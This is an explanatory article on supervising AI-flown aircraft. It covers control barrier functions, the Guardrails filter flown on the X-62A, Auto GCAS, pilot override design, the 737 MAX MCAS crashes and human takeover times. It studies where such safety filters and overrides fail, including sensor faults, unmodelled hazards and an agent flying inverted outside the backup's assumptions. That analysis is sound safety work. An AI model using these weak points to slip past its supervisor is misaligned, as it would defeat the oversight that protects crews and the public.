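Many filters rely on a control barrier function, which is a number *h* that measures the margin left before a limit. It is positive on the safe side and zero at the limit. The filter allows the margin to shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

Suppose *h* is the height above an altitude floor and *α* is 0.5 per second. At 1,000 feet above the floor, the aircraft may descend at up to 500 feet per second. At 100 feet it may descend at up to 50 feet per second, and at the floor it may not descend at all. The filter then searches for the command that obeys the rule and is closest to the agent's. If the agent's command already obeys the rule, the filter changes nothing.

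Aircraft complicate this in two ways. A pilot or agent commands a pull or a roll rather than a vertical speed, and a pull takes time to change the flight path, so designers have to build more elaborate functions that account for the delay. The controls also have limits, so the aircraft may be unable to carry out the command that the rule requires.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* addresses the delay but leaves the limits on the controls for later work. Capping the commands, or relaxing the rule whenever it becomes impossible to obey, would void the formal guarantee. The researchers instead tuned their controllers until the commands stayed reasonable in simulation. This is a sensible engineering choice, but the proof does not cover the hardest cases, in which the aircraft needs the full range of its controls.

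### How Guardrails blends two commands

Singletary and colleagues designed a system called Guardrails in the opposite order. They first chose a manoeuvre that the aircraft can fly, then worked out where it would be enough to keep the aircraft safe. Their backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, made in whichever direction is shorter. Staying level keeps the aircraft between its altitude floor and ceiling, and reversing direction takes it away from a boundary.

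The calculation has three steps.

1. **Margin.** Each limit has a margin: height above the floor, depth below the ceiling, or time until the aircraft reaches the boundary. The smallest of these is *h*(*x*), where *x* is the aircraft's current state. The permitted states are those with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0.
2. **Prediction.** The computer simulates what would happen if the backup turn began now and lasted for *T* seconds. It takes the smallest margin along the way, and also checks that the turn is complete at the end:

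   *h*ᵢ(*x*) = min { smallest *h* during the turn, *h*_b at time *T* }

   Here *h*_b is a number that is zero or more once the aircraft has turned round. The safe set consists of all states with *h*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ 0.
3. **Blend.** The aircraft receives a mixture of the pilot's command and the backup turn's command:

   *k* = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup, with *λ* = exp(−*β* × max(0, *h*ᵢ))

The backup's share of the control is *λ*, and *β* sets how late and how steeply that share rises. With *β* = 1, the share is about 5% at a margin of 3 and about 50% at a margin of 0.7. The table also includes an invented case where the pilot commands a roll rate of 40 degrees per second towards a boundary and the backup turn requires 20 degrees per second away from it.

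| Predicted margin *h*ᵢ | Backup's share *λ* | Roll command that reaches the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 37 degrees per second towards the boundary |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 10 degrees per second towards it |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | About zero |
| 0 | 1 | 20 degrees per second away from it |

A pilot who holds the stick over in this example therefore feels the roll weaken, stop and then reverse, with no sudden cut-off. Under this formula the backup's share never falls to zero, but at a margin of 10 it is below one part in 20,000, which is too small for the pilot to notice.

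The aircraft cannot leave the safe set because, at the edge, the backup's share is 1 and the aircraft flies exactly the backup turn. By definition, that turn works from every state in the set. This argument also requires the aircraft to remain safe after the turn. That holds for a single straight boundary, the kind Singletary and colleagues define, because an aircraft that has turned round can keep flying away from it.

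The proof holds whether the pilot's command comes from a person, an agent, a random number generator or any other source, as long as the command doesn't jump infinitely often. The blend also takes little computation because it avoids calculating how the whole predicted path would shift with each small change in the starting state. Similar filters need that calculation, which becomes demanding for an aircraft model with eight variables.

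### The flights of September 2024

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew 14 test points in five flights, often deliberately trying to exceed the limits.

- **Load factor.** The test allowed between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard and asked for far more, and Guardrails capped the command at the limit. The measured load still went past the limits by fractions of a g.
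- **Altitude.** The floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700 feet. Starting a little below 21,000 feet, the pilot tried to push through the ceiling and then through the floor. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some share of the control.
- **Boundary.** The aircraft flew straight at a line on the map, and Guardrails banked it until it was flying parallel to the line. The pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards the line, without success.
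- **Combinations.** In one test the pilot attacked the boundary and the floor together. Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees, an angle at which a level turn needs about 3.9 g, just inside the 4 g limit. Another test lasted ten minutes and included several attempts to break the limits.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, despite small excesses in load. Guardrails models the load as a simple lag, which approaches the commanded value smoothly and never overshoots, but the real aircraft's load did overshoot. The paper suggests an easy remedy of capping the command slightly inside the true limit.

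The same question applies to the rest of the model. It treats the aircraft as a point and assumes that there is no wind or sideslip and that the aircraft goes where its nose points. In the earlier example of a 60-degree turn at 200 metres per second, a 50-metre-per-second wind blowing towards the boundary would carry the jet about a kilometre further than the model predicts. Guardrails recalculates as the aircraft moves, so it would detect the drift, but a pilot who had pushed up to the edge would have no room to correct it.

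Singletary and colleagues reply that simplified models have supported practical guarantees for drones and walking robots, whose full behaviour is also much more complicated. That is a fair reason for optimism, but those guarantees hold when the real machine follows the simple model closely enough. For a fighter, somebody has to measure how closely it does so at all the speeds and in all the weather for which the developers claim it is safe.

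One weakness of the model is how it handles speed. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some of the tests. An aircraft that has lost half its speed can produce only about a quarter of its earlier maximum lift, so it may be unable to pull the load that the backup turn requires. Singletary and colleagues propose limiting pitch and the angle between the wing and the airflow to address this.

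While the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed for roughly 50 seconds as the backup's share of control rose and fell. Giving the backup more control would have damped the motion, but the team thought it more important for the pilot to keep some authority near the limit. With an agent flying, there would be less reason to protect its authority, and a designer might well give the backup more control.

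The paper's introduction presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both human pilots and AI controllers, but only a human flew in these tests. It is unclear whether a human or an agent would be harder to contain. The test pilot was trying to break the limits, which an agent would normally have no reward for doing. But the pilot also knew what they were, flew as instructed and approached the limits in ways that come naturally to a person. An agent might, for example, roll upside down and push the stick forward, and the backup turn assumes that the aircraft is upright.

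The 14 successes also can't show much about reliability. Even if the test points had been a random sample of flying, they would rule out only failure rates above about 19%, with 95% confidence. The flights are better evidence that the method can work on a real fighter, which nobody had shown before.

### Auto GCAS and its service record

Run-time assurance's long record in ordinary service comes from supervising people. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no machine learning, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and takes control at the last moment to prevent a crash. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system was built because 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occurred when pilots flew undamaged aircraft into the ground.

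Some of those pilots had lost consciousness. In one case that Lockheed Martin describes, a student with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and began pulling up, and the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder.

The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported. Hobbs and Li gave the same count in 2023, so either nobody has confirmed a save since then or the company is repeating an old number.

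A save count is limited evidence because it leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and times it took control unnecessarily. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, gives 98% as the share of such crashes it can prevent. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) presents the same figure as a design goal measured against past accidents, not a success rate from service.

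Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards and found that their trust in Auto GCAS depended above all on its ability to avoid false alarms. Pilots can switch the system off, so a version that annoyed them with needless activations might have prevented few crashes, however good its predictions were. One pilot in a study that Hobbs and Li cite thought a single mistake would probably make pilots turn it off.

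The engineers dealt with this by measuring when an intervention stops being annoying. Pilots dived towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to identify runs in which they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers compared the times at which the pilots pulled up with the last moment at which the hardest possible pull would still clear the ground. They call the time between the two the "nuisance budget", and Auto GCAS has to act within it.

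As a hypothetical example, if the budget is 1.5 seconds and the aircraft is losing 500 feet every second, an error of 150 feet in the terrain map or the aircraft's height uses up 0.3 seconds, a fifth of the budget. Activating earlier would protect better against such errors, but pilots would consider more of the activations a nuisance.

One way to count false alarms safely is to run the software without letting it move the controls. In Have Raider, an earlier formation-flying test on the same aircraft (then designated the NF-16D), an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft only recorded when it would have intervened. The safety pilot remained the main protection against a collision. Engineers could test an agent's limits the same way before relying on them.

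The test pilots strongly accepted the system once the false alarms had been dealt with. They liked that the roll and pull resembled what they would have done themselves, and that two arrowheads on the head-up display moved toward each other as an activation approached. Lyons and colleagues saw a risk that pilots could use the display, which shows how much margin is left, to fly closer to the ground. The interviews involved people who had worked with the system during testing, so they are weaker evidence about pilots in ordinary squadrons.

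Air forces continue to buy Auto GCAS. The US Navy is to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, and Israel has ordered it for its F-16s in a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

Auto GCAS is therefore good evidence that simple software can take control of a fighter at the right moment and then return it. Applying that evidence to an agent needs care, because the designers ranked the system's rules for human pilots: do no harm, do not get in the way, and then avoid the collision. When the system's data may be wrong, this order favours not intervening, which is sensible if the pilot is usually competent and awake. If an unproven agent is flying, not intervening may be the more dangerous choice.

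### What the limits leave out

Some hazards, like the jet wash in Have Leash, have no automatic limit to guard against them. The lost airspeed in the Guardrails tests is a mild example. The software enforced limits on height, position and load while the aircraft became less able to manoeuvre. Other aircraft are a more serious hazard. The level turn takes no account of traffic, and Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance to future work. Auto GCAS likewise prevents only collisions with the ground, so Lockheed Martin and the government had to develop a separate system for mid-air collisions and then one that combined the two.

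Adding limits is hard because a manoeuvre that respects one can break another. Pulling up at 5 g to avoid the ground could put the aircraft in the path of a jet above it. A backup manoeuvre has to satisfy every limit at once, so the set of states from which any single manoeuvre works shrinks as limits are added. The resulting safe set can be so small that the agent has hardly any room to fly.

Run-time assurance also depends on accurate measurements. The Guardrails proof assumes the aircraft's state is known, so if the navigation system reports an altitude 500 feet too high, the software will enforce a floor 500 feet too low, with no sign of trouble.

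Equipment failures can have a similar effect. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, people asked why the fleet still lacked Auto GCAS. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor, Huang Yang-te, cautioned against blaming the accident on its absence, because Auto GCAS gets its data from the aircraft's mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

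Even perfect limits would not stop an AI from making bad decisions within them. In the 2025 missile flights, a run could end with a simulated hit on the X-62A even though the aircraft had stayed within its safety parameters throughout. An agent that flies safely but loses every fight, or burns too much fuel to complete its task, needs a different kind of test.

An agent may also come to depend on the limits. Hobbs and colleagues point out that run-time assurance can operate during training, where it stops the agent from exploring dangerous states. But an agent trained with such a filter may never have learned to avoid those states by itself. Anyone who later changed the filter, or removed it to save weight or computing power, would have to test the agent again.

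The hardest gap to close is in limits that depend on identifying what the vehicle is acting on. Height, speed and position make good limits because ordinary instruments can measure them, so the checker can be much simpler than the agent. A car's emergency braking is a weaker safeguard because it cannot stop for a pedestrian its sensors have missed, and it needs learned software to decide whether a shape is a pedestrian. An engineer could write a simple limit that stops a weapon from firing outside a marked area, but a limit against firing at an airliner would need software that can tell an airliner from a bomber. That software would probably be another neural network that nobody can trace back to its requirements.

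## How control passes between the AI and the human

When the automatic limits are not enough, a person has to take control from the agent and fly or drive the vehicle from wherever the agent left it.

### Four kinds of handover

On the X-62A, the pilot flies to the planned height and speed before anyone engages an agent, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023). Nobody prepares the return to human control in this way, so a pilot who shuts off the agent takes over at whatever speed, height and attitude the aircraft has reached. Taking control with a switch, like the one in the VENOM F-16s, needs little announcement because the person taking over has chosen the moment.

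When a pilot takes over, the state of the aircraft can matter more than the switch that transfers control. Suppose a pilot disconnects an agent when the jet is pointing 60 degrees below the horizon at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots). Levelling out with a 5 g pull at constant speed would take roughly 750 metres of height, and the jet would lose about another 200 metres for every second before the pull begins. A slow, nose-high jet poses a different problem, because it has little speed to convert into height.

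Trim, the setting that lets an aircraft hold its attitude with no force on the controls, is harder to notice. The F-16's computer trims the jet automatically, so a safety pilot should feel no unexpected force on the stick. On older designs such as the Boeing 737, an autopilot can leave the tail set at an angle that the pilot notices only when they have to push or pull on the controls.

In cars, the driver usually takes over by pressing the brake or turning the wheel harder than a set threshold, and the steering software gives way. If the threshold is too low, a knee or a pothole can cancel the automatic steering. If it is too high, a weak or startled driver may not reach it. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment in Europe and elsewhere, sets a maximum of 50 newtons for overriding lane-keeping, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The driver may also take over only part of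 the driving. In some cars, turning the wheel cancels the automatic steering but leaves cruise control holding the speed, and the car signals this only with a chime and a changed icon.

When the automation disconnects itself, the human cannot choose when to take over. A safety trip on the X-62A steadies the aircraft before handing it over, but many autopilots disconnect with only an alarm when their data become unreliable. The pilot's own instruments are also likely to be wrong at those times.

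With gradual blending, as in Guardrails, there is no single moment of handover. Singletary and colleagues tuned the backup turn partly on how pilots said it felt. Smoothness makes the aircraft easier to fly, but it also makes the software's intervention harder to notice, since the main sign of it is that the aircraft responds less than the pilot's stick input commands. That was acceptable for a test pilot who was deliberately testing the limits, but a supervisor who was not expecting it might need a light or a sound as well.

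### Who has priority

On most test aircraft the human can always cut off the agent. Protective automation is a separate matter, and there the human may lose.

| Vehicle | Human against the agent or autopilot | Human against protective automation |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A | The safety pilot can disconnect the agent at any time | The F-16's own computer still limits load and angle of attack after the agent has gone |
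| F-16 with Auto GCAS | The pilot is normally flying | The software takes control briefly to avoid the ground; pilots can switch it off |
| Airbus fly-by-wire airliners | Pilots can disconnect the autopilot | In normal operation, no amount of stick takes the aircraft past its limits on load, bank and angle of attack |
| Boeing 777 and 787 | Pilots can disconnect the autopilot | The controls get heavier near a limit, but a determined pilot can push through |
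| Car with driver assistance | The driver's brake or steering cancels it | The driver can usually steer or accelerate out of emergency braking, but cannot cancel antilock braking from the pedal |

Each rule reflects a judgement about whether the pilot or the computer is more likely to be wrong near the limit. Hard limits protect against a confused pilot as long as the sensors are right. In October 2008 a faulty data unit on a Qantas A330 sent false angle-of-attack readings, and the flight computers pushed the nose down sharply in cruise. The captain pulled back, but at first the aircraft did not respond. More than 100 people were hurt. A pilot with final authority could have stopped the dive sooner, but the same authority could let a confused pilot stall the aircraft.

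A rule can also give the human priority at every instant and still let the automation prevail over several minutes, as the rule on the Boeing 737 MAX did.

### The 737 MAX: an override on paper

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software with fixed thresholds, not machine learning, and engineers could read every line of it. Boeing added it because the 737 MAX's engines made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the regulations allow. The engines were larger than those on the previous 737 and mounted higher and further forward.

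MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle sets the trim. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, for up to 2.5 degrees (FAA, 2020). MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps up, when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed a threshold. It took that angle from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

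The pilots could use thumb switches on the control wheel to move the stabiliser electrically, which interrupted MCAS. They could also disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, then turn a trim wheel by hand. US rules require that pilots can counter a failure in such a system without exceptional skill or strength, by switching it off or by moving the controls in the normal direction.

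Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and therefore had to meet less demanding requirements. The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and acting at once. Indonesian investigators put the assumed response time at three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. A US House committee put it at four, and found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test. MCAS moves the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and completes its full 2.5-degree movement in ten.

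The simulator tests behind the rating also left out most of what a crew would experience. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, reports that Boeing simulated the stabiliser movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. A faulty sensor also triggers the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagree. Unlike the test pilots, who faced a single problem, the airline crews had to work out which of several to deal with.

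In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The crew saw the stabiliser moving by itself and used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. When the captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew used the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

The next crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and never used the cutout switches. They countered MCAS with the thumb switches, but it could issue a new command five seconds after each correction. Extending the flaps stopped the commands for almost two minutes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully correct the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

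The FAA then ordered crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. It inferred from the earlier crew's success that an average crew could handle the failure without warning. Two crews had faced the failure by then and one had crashed, which was weak support for relying on an average crew.

On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off. The Ethiopian summary and French comments in BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* describe the sequence. The pilots took off with a stabiliser setting of 5.6 units, where lower settings push the nose down. The autopilot then flew for 33 seconds and, to reach a falsely high minimum speed, moved the setting to 4.6 before disconnecting. MCAS then lowered it to 2.1 in nine seconds.

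The captain pulled with more than 90 pounds of force but corrected the trim only briefly with his electric thumb switches. MCAS activated again, and this time he trimmed for nine seconds. While he was still trimming, the crew moved the stabiliser trim switches to cutout, as the FAA's directive instructed. The flight recorder later logged another MCAS command with no movement of the stabiliser, so the cutout worked. But the cutout also disconnected the captain's thumb switches. The stabiliser stayed at 2.3 units, and the captain was pulling 80 pounds to stay level at 332 knots, only about 1,400 feet above the airport's elevation.

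The pilots then had only the hand wheel to move the stabiliser. On the cockpit recording both strained to turn it and remarked that it was not working, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Pulling the column raises the elevator, the hinged surface behind the stabiliser, and the air then pushes the stabiliser in the opposite direction to the one the wheel has to move it. Letting go of the column would have made the wheel easier to turn but dropped the nose. The engines were still at take-off thrust, so the speed kept rising, and these air loads grow with the square of speed. At 332 knots they were about twice what they would have been at the 238 knots the crew had selected.

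The recorder shows two short electric corrections nearly three minutes after the cutout, which means the switches were no longer in cutout. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1.0. The aircraft dived at more than 40 degrees, and all 157 people on board died.

The investigators disagreed about the crew's part in the crash. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, accepted that MCAS had contributed but criticised the Ethiopian report for neglecting the pilots' performance. The pilots had not reduced thrust, had used too little electric trim, and had not carried out the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer had 300 flying hours. The NTSB added that Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before the crash. These criticisms seem fair, and a different crew might have survived. But Boeing's safety analysis depended on how the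 crews actually flying the aircraft would respond with the stick shaker going and their instruments in conflict.

The redesign limited MCAS in several ways:

- MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. They differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and by 59 on the Ethiopian one.
- It acts once for each period of high angle of attack, and a pilot's use of the thumb switches no longer resets it.
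- It stops before the stabiliser reaches a position that the pilots could not counter with the column alone.
- A new monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down faulty trim commands.

Boeing also revised the procedures and training. The most important change was the FAA's requirement that, after any foreseeable stabiliser failure, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The crew still has the override, but the safety analysis no longer depends on their using it within seconds.

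### What an override needs

**Independence.** The Ethiopian crew could cut off MCAS, but the bad sensor that set it off had also filled the cockpit with false warnings. The same fault made the override necessary and harder for the crew to use. In the risk calculation for the illustrative F-16 case, a shared fault like this would raise *h*, the chance that the pilot fails, just when the pilot is needed. The X-62A does better in one respect. Chris Cotting, research director at the Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense that the simulation system and the module that hosts the agents were "completely independent" of the F-16's flight control system.

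**Authority.** A human who takes over must be able to undo what the automation has already done, as well as stop it. The cutout switches disabled both MCAS and the only motor strong enough to reverse its effect at that speed. By the end the crew was pulling with up to 110 pounds (490 newtons) of force, almost ten times what Regulation 79 allows for overriding a car's lane-keeping. A better cutout would have disconnected only the software and left the pilots their electric trim.

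The human needs a clear signal of who is in control and what to do first. MCAS had no alert of its own. Its signs were a turning trim wheel and a heavier control column, amid alarms associated with other problems. The NTSB recommended tools to direct pilots to the highest-priority action. The equivalent for an agent is a distinct tone and light that mean "you have control" and that no other event can trigger.

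The override has to come while the human can still save the vehicle. The X-62A's reduced flight envelope leaves room for that. MCAS left no such margin, because each new command moved the stabiliser further from wherever it already was. Designers can test an agent for this by stopping simulated runs at random moments and checking whether a pilot could recover from each one. An agent that often passes through unrecoverable states has no effective override in those states, even if the button works.

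**Regular testing.** An override that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing. After upgrading the X-62A, the team flew it to check that the jet still reverted to its normal controls when the experimental system disengaged, "proving that none of that broke", as Cotting put it. He did not say how violent the manoeuvres were. Tests also need to include the worst conditions and the people who will use the override. After the 737 MAX accidents, the FAA required tests of the forces on the trim wheel, and testers used a mock-up to measure how hard pilots could turn it. A safety argument that relied on the wheel would have needed those measurements from the start.

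### When taking over is the mistake

Overrides can cause accidents too. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was in steady cruise, and holding its attitude would probably have been enough to keep it flying safely. Instead the pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The loss of airspeed data had also removed the limits that would normally have prevented the stall. Drivers can make the same kind of error by grabbing the wheel when the car was about to steer correctly.

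Whether an override is worth having therefore depends on two rates. It reduces accidents if

*p* × *s* > *q* × *c*

where *p* is how often the agent needs rescuing, *s* is the share of those cases the human saves, *q* is how often the human takes over needlessly, and *c* is the chance that a needless takeover causes an accident. Suppose that an agent needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, the human succeeds nine times in ten, needless takeovers happen once in 50 hours, and one in 10,000 of them ends badly. Over a million hours the override prevents 900 accidents and causes two. If engineers then improve the agent until it needs rescuing once in a million hours, and nothing else changes, the override prevents about one accident and still causes two.

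These figures are invented, and *c* is probably the hardest to measure. But the objection clearly gets stronger as agents improve. It is weak for experimental agents like those on the X-62A, because a needless takeover there usually wastes only one test run.

Designers can also reduce *c* while keeping the override. They can steady the vehicle before handing it over, keep the protective limits working afterwards, and return steering and speed together so that the driver does not have to guess which one the car still controls. Making it harder to switch the automation back on can be risky. The FAA had told MAX crews to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight, which was sensible if the crew could turn the trim wheel by hand. The Ethiopian pilots could not, and restoring power to the motor was probably their only remaining way to move the stabiliser.

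## Whether the human can notice and act in time

The risk calculation for the illustrative F-16 flight assumed that if the automatic limits failed, the safety pilot would also fail one time in ten. That number was invented, and nobody has published a measured rate for the X-62A. But psychologists have spent decades timing people as they take over from automation, and accident investigators have reconstructed some takeovers second by second.

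### The steps of a takeover

To take over, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and move the controls. Then the vehicle has to respond. All of this must happen in the time left before the accident.

The FAA's advisory circular on avoiding mid-air collisions gives a time, derived from military data, for each step in a pilot's seeing and reacting to another aircraft on a collision course.

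| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The pilot sees an object and recognises it as an aircraft | 1.1 |
| Understand | The pilot realises that the two are on a collision course | 5.0 |
| Decide | The pilot chooses which way to turn | 4.0 |
| Move | The pilot's hands move the controls | 0.4 |
| Vehicle response | The aircraft begins to change its path | 2.0 |
| Total | | 12.5 |

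Understanding and deciding take up nine of the 12.5 seconds, so a better-placed switch would save little. A pilot who expects a particular failure can do much of that thinking beforehand. Under FAA guidance, test pilots checking how an aircraft copes with an autopilot failure wait only three seconds in cruise, and one second on an approach to land, between recognising the failure and correcting it.

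Those delays start with recognising the failure, which can be the hardest part with an agent. An autopilot usually sounds an alarm when it loses its data, but an agent may give a bad command without any fault that would trigger one, so the safety pilot has to judge from the aircraft's movement. That is harder when good agents also fly strangely. The X-62A agent that turned left by banking right and pushing was doing nothing dangerous, but a pilot seeing that for the first time would have needed a moment to be sure.

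### Head-on at 1,200 miles per hour

In the X-62A's 2023 dogfights, Kohler reported, the aircraft got "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". That speed is 1,760 feet per second, so

2,000 ÷ 1,760 ≈ 1.1 seconds

The calculation is right only if 1,200 mph is the closing speed, the rate at which the gap between the two aircraft was shrinking. Defense News (2024) instead reported that the jets flew at up to 1,200 mph, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* gave their speed as Mach 2, which is faster.

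The 1,200 mph figure is much more plausible as a closing speed. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen of the Test Pilot School, who gave the figure while describing nose-to-nose engagements, in which two jets each flying at 600 mph close at 1,200 mph. A single jet flying at 1,200 mph could hardly dogfight, because a level 5 g turn would have a radius of about six kilometres, against 1.5 kilometres at 600 mph. In May 2024 the Air Force let a reporter watch a similar flight. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) gives the X-62A's speed as more than 550 mph and the distance between the jets as under 1,000 feet. Two jets flying straight at each other at 550 mph would close a 1,000-foot gap in about 0.6 seconds.

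The 1.1 seconds is better understood as the time the jets would have taken to close the 2,000 feet between them if one had been pointing at the other. It is also not strictly a time to collision, because if 2,000 feet was the distance at which they passed each other, they were never going to hit.

If that happened, a pilot waiting for a signal would need about 0.2 seconds to react to it, and the FAA allows another 0.4 for moving the controls. That leaves half a second, in which a 5 g pull shifts the jet's path by about six metres, less than an F-16's ten-metre wingspan. This assumes that the jet reaches 5 g instantly and that the pilot already knows which way to go. Adding the FAA's times for understanding and deciding would use up the remaining time before the pilot started to move the controls.

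At such moments, safety therefore depends on how far apart the planners kept the aircraft and on the automatic limits. Military pilots already rely on rules set in advance to avoid hitting each other. A U.S. Navy training manual warns that closure rates are often hard to perceive and tells pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart. Under U.S. Navy rules for dogfight training, two aircraft passing head-on must each keep to the side already established, or give way to the right if there is none. A pilot who loses sight of the other aircraft must announce it. For major exercises, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) requires directors to plan the separation of aircraft by time, area or altitude.

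Such rules make the pilot decide earlier. At a closing speed of 1,200 mph, two nautical miles take nearly seven seconds. A safety pilot can feasibly follow a rule to disconnect the agent if the geometry looks wrong at that distance. Even so, pilots sometimes get this wrong when they are flying themselves. Col. James Valpiani, then the Test Pilot School's commandant, pointed out that there had been dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s in recent decades, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

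### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured far more takeovers in cars than in aircraft, mostly in simulators. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies and found that drivers first intervened an average of about 2.7 seconds after the car's request or the event itself. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20.

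Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when holding a phone or tablet. Zhang and colleagues also found that response times varied widely in conditions where the average was slow. This variation matters more than the average because a designer has to allow for drivers who respond slowly.

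In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers resume control in a simulated motorway drive with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were just watching and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph covers half a mile. In a companion study, 12 drivers in a Tesla on a public motorway generally took over faster than drivers in the simulator, though the two sets of times correlated strongly. Simulators may exaggerate the delay somewhat, but the drivers on the road also knew they were in an experiment.

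Drivers can take over quickly but badly. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those given five seconds decided faster but generally made worse choices. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. Most published takeover times are measured only to the first touch of the wheel or brake, so they leave out most of this period.

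Some drivers don't take over at all, even while looking at the danger. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, reports test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. For 76 of them, the vehicle ahead then swerved away to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation ignored. Although the researchers had told them about the system's limits, 21 of the 76 hit the object with their eyes on it. They had noticed it but apparently expected the car to deal with it. Some of them probably assumed that the experimenters would not let them crash. A system that checked only where drivers were looking would still have rated them attentive.

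### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, argued that designers automate tasks because they think people do them unreliably, but leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate. The operator ends up monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails, which may be harder than the original job.

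Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In Mackworth's classic experiment, reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps for two hours and reported the rare double steps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour.

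Later work suggests that boredom is only part of the problem. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people did simulated flying tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. People who only had to monitor the gauges caught nearly all of the failures. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested a failure that happens once, which is the case that matters most for a good agent. People were more likely to miss it late in a 30-minute session than early.

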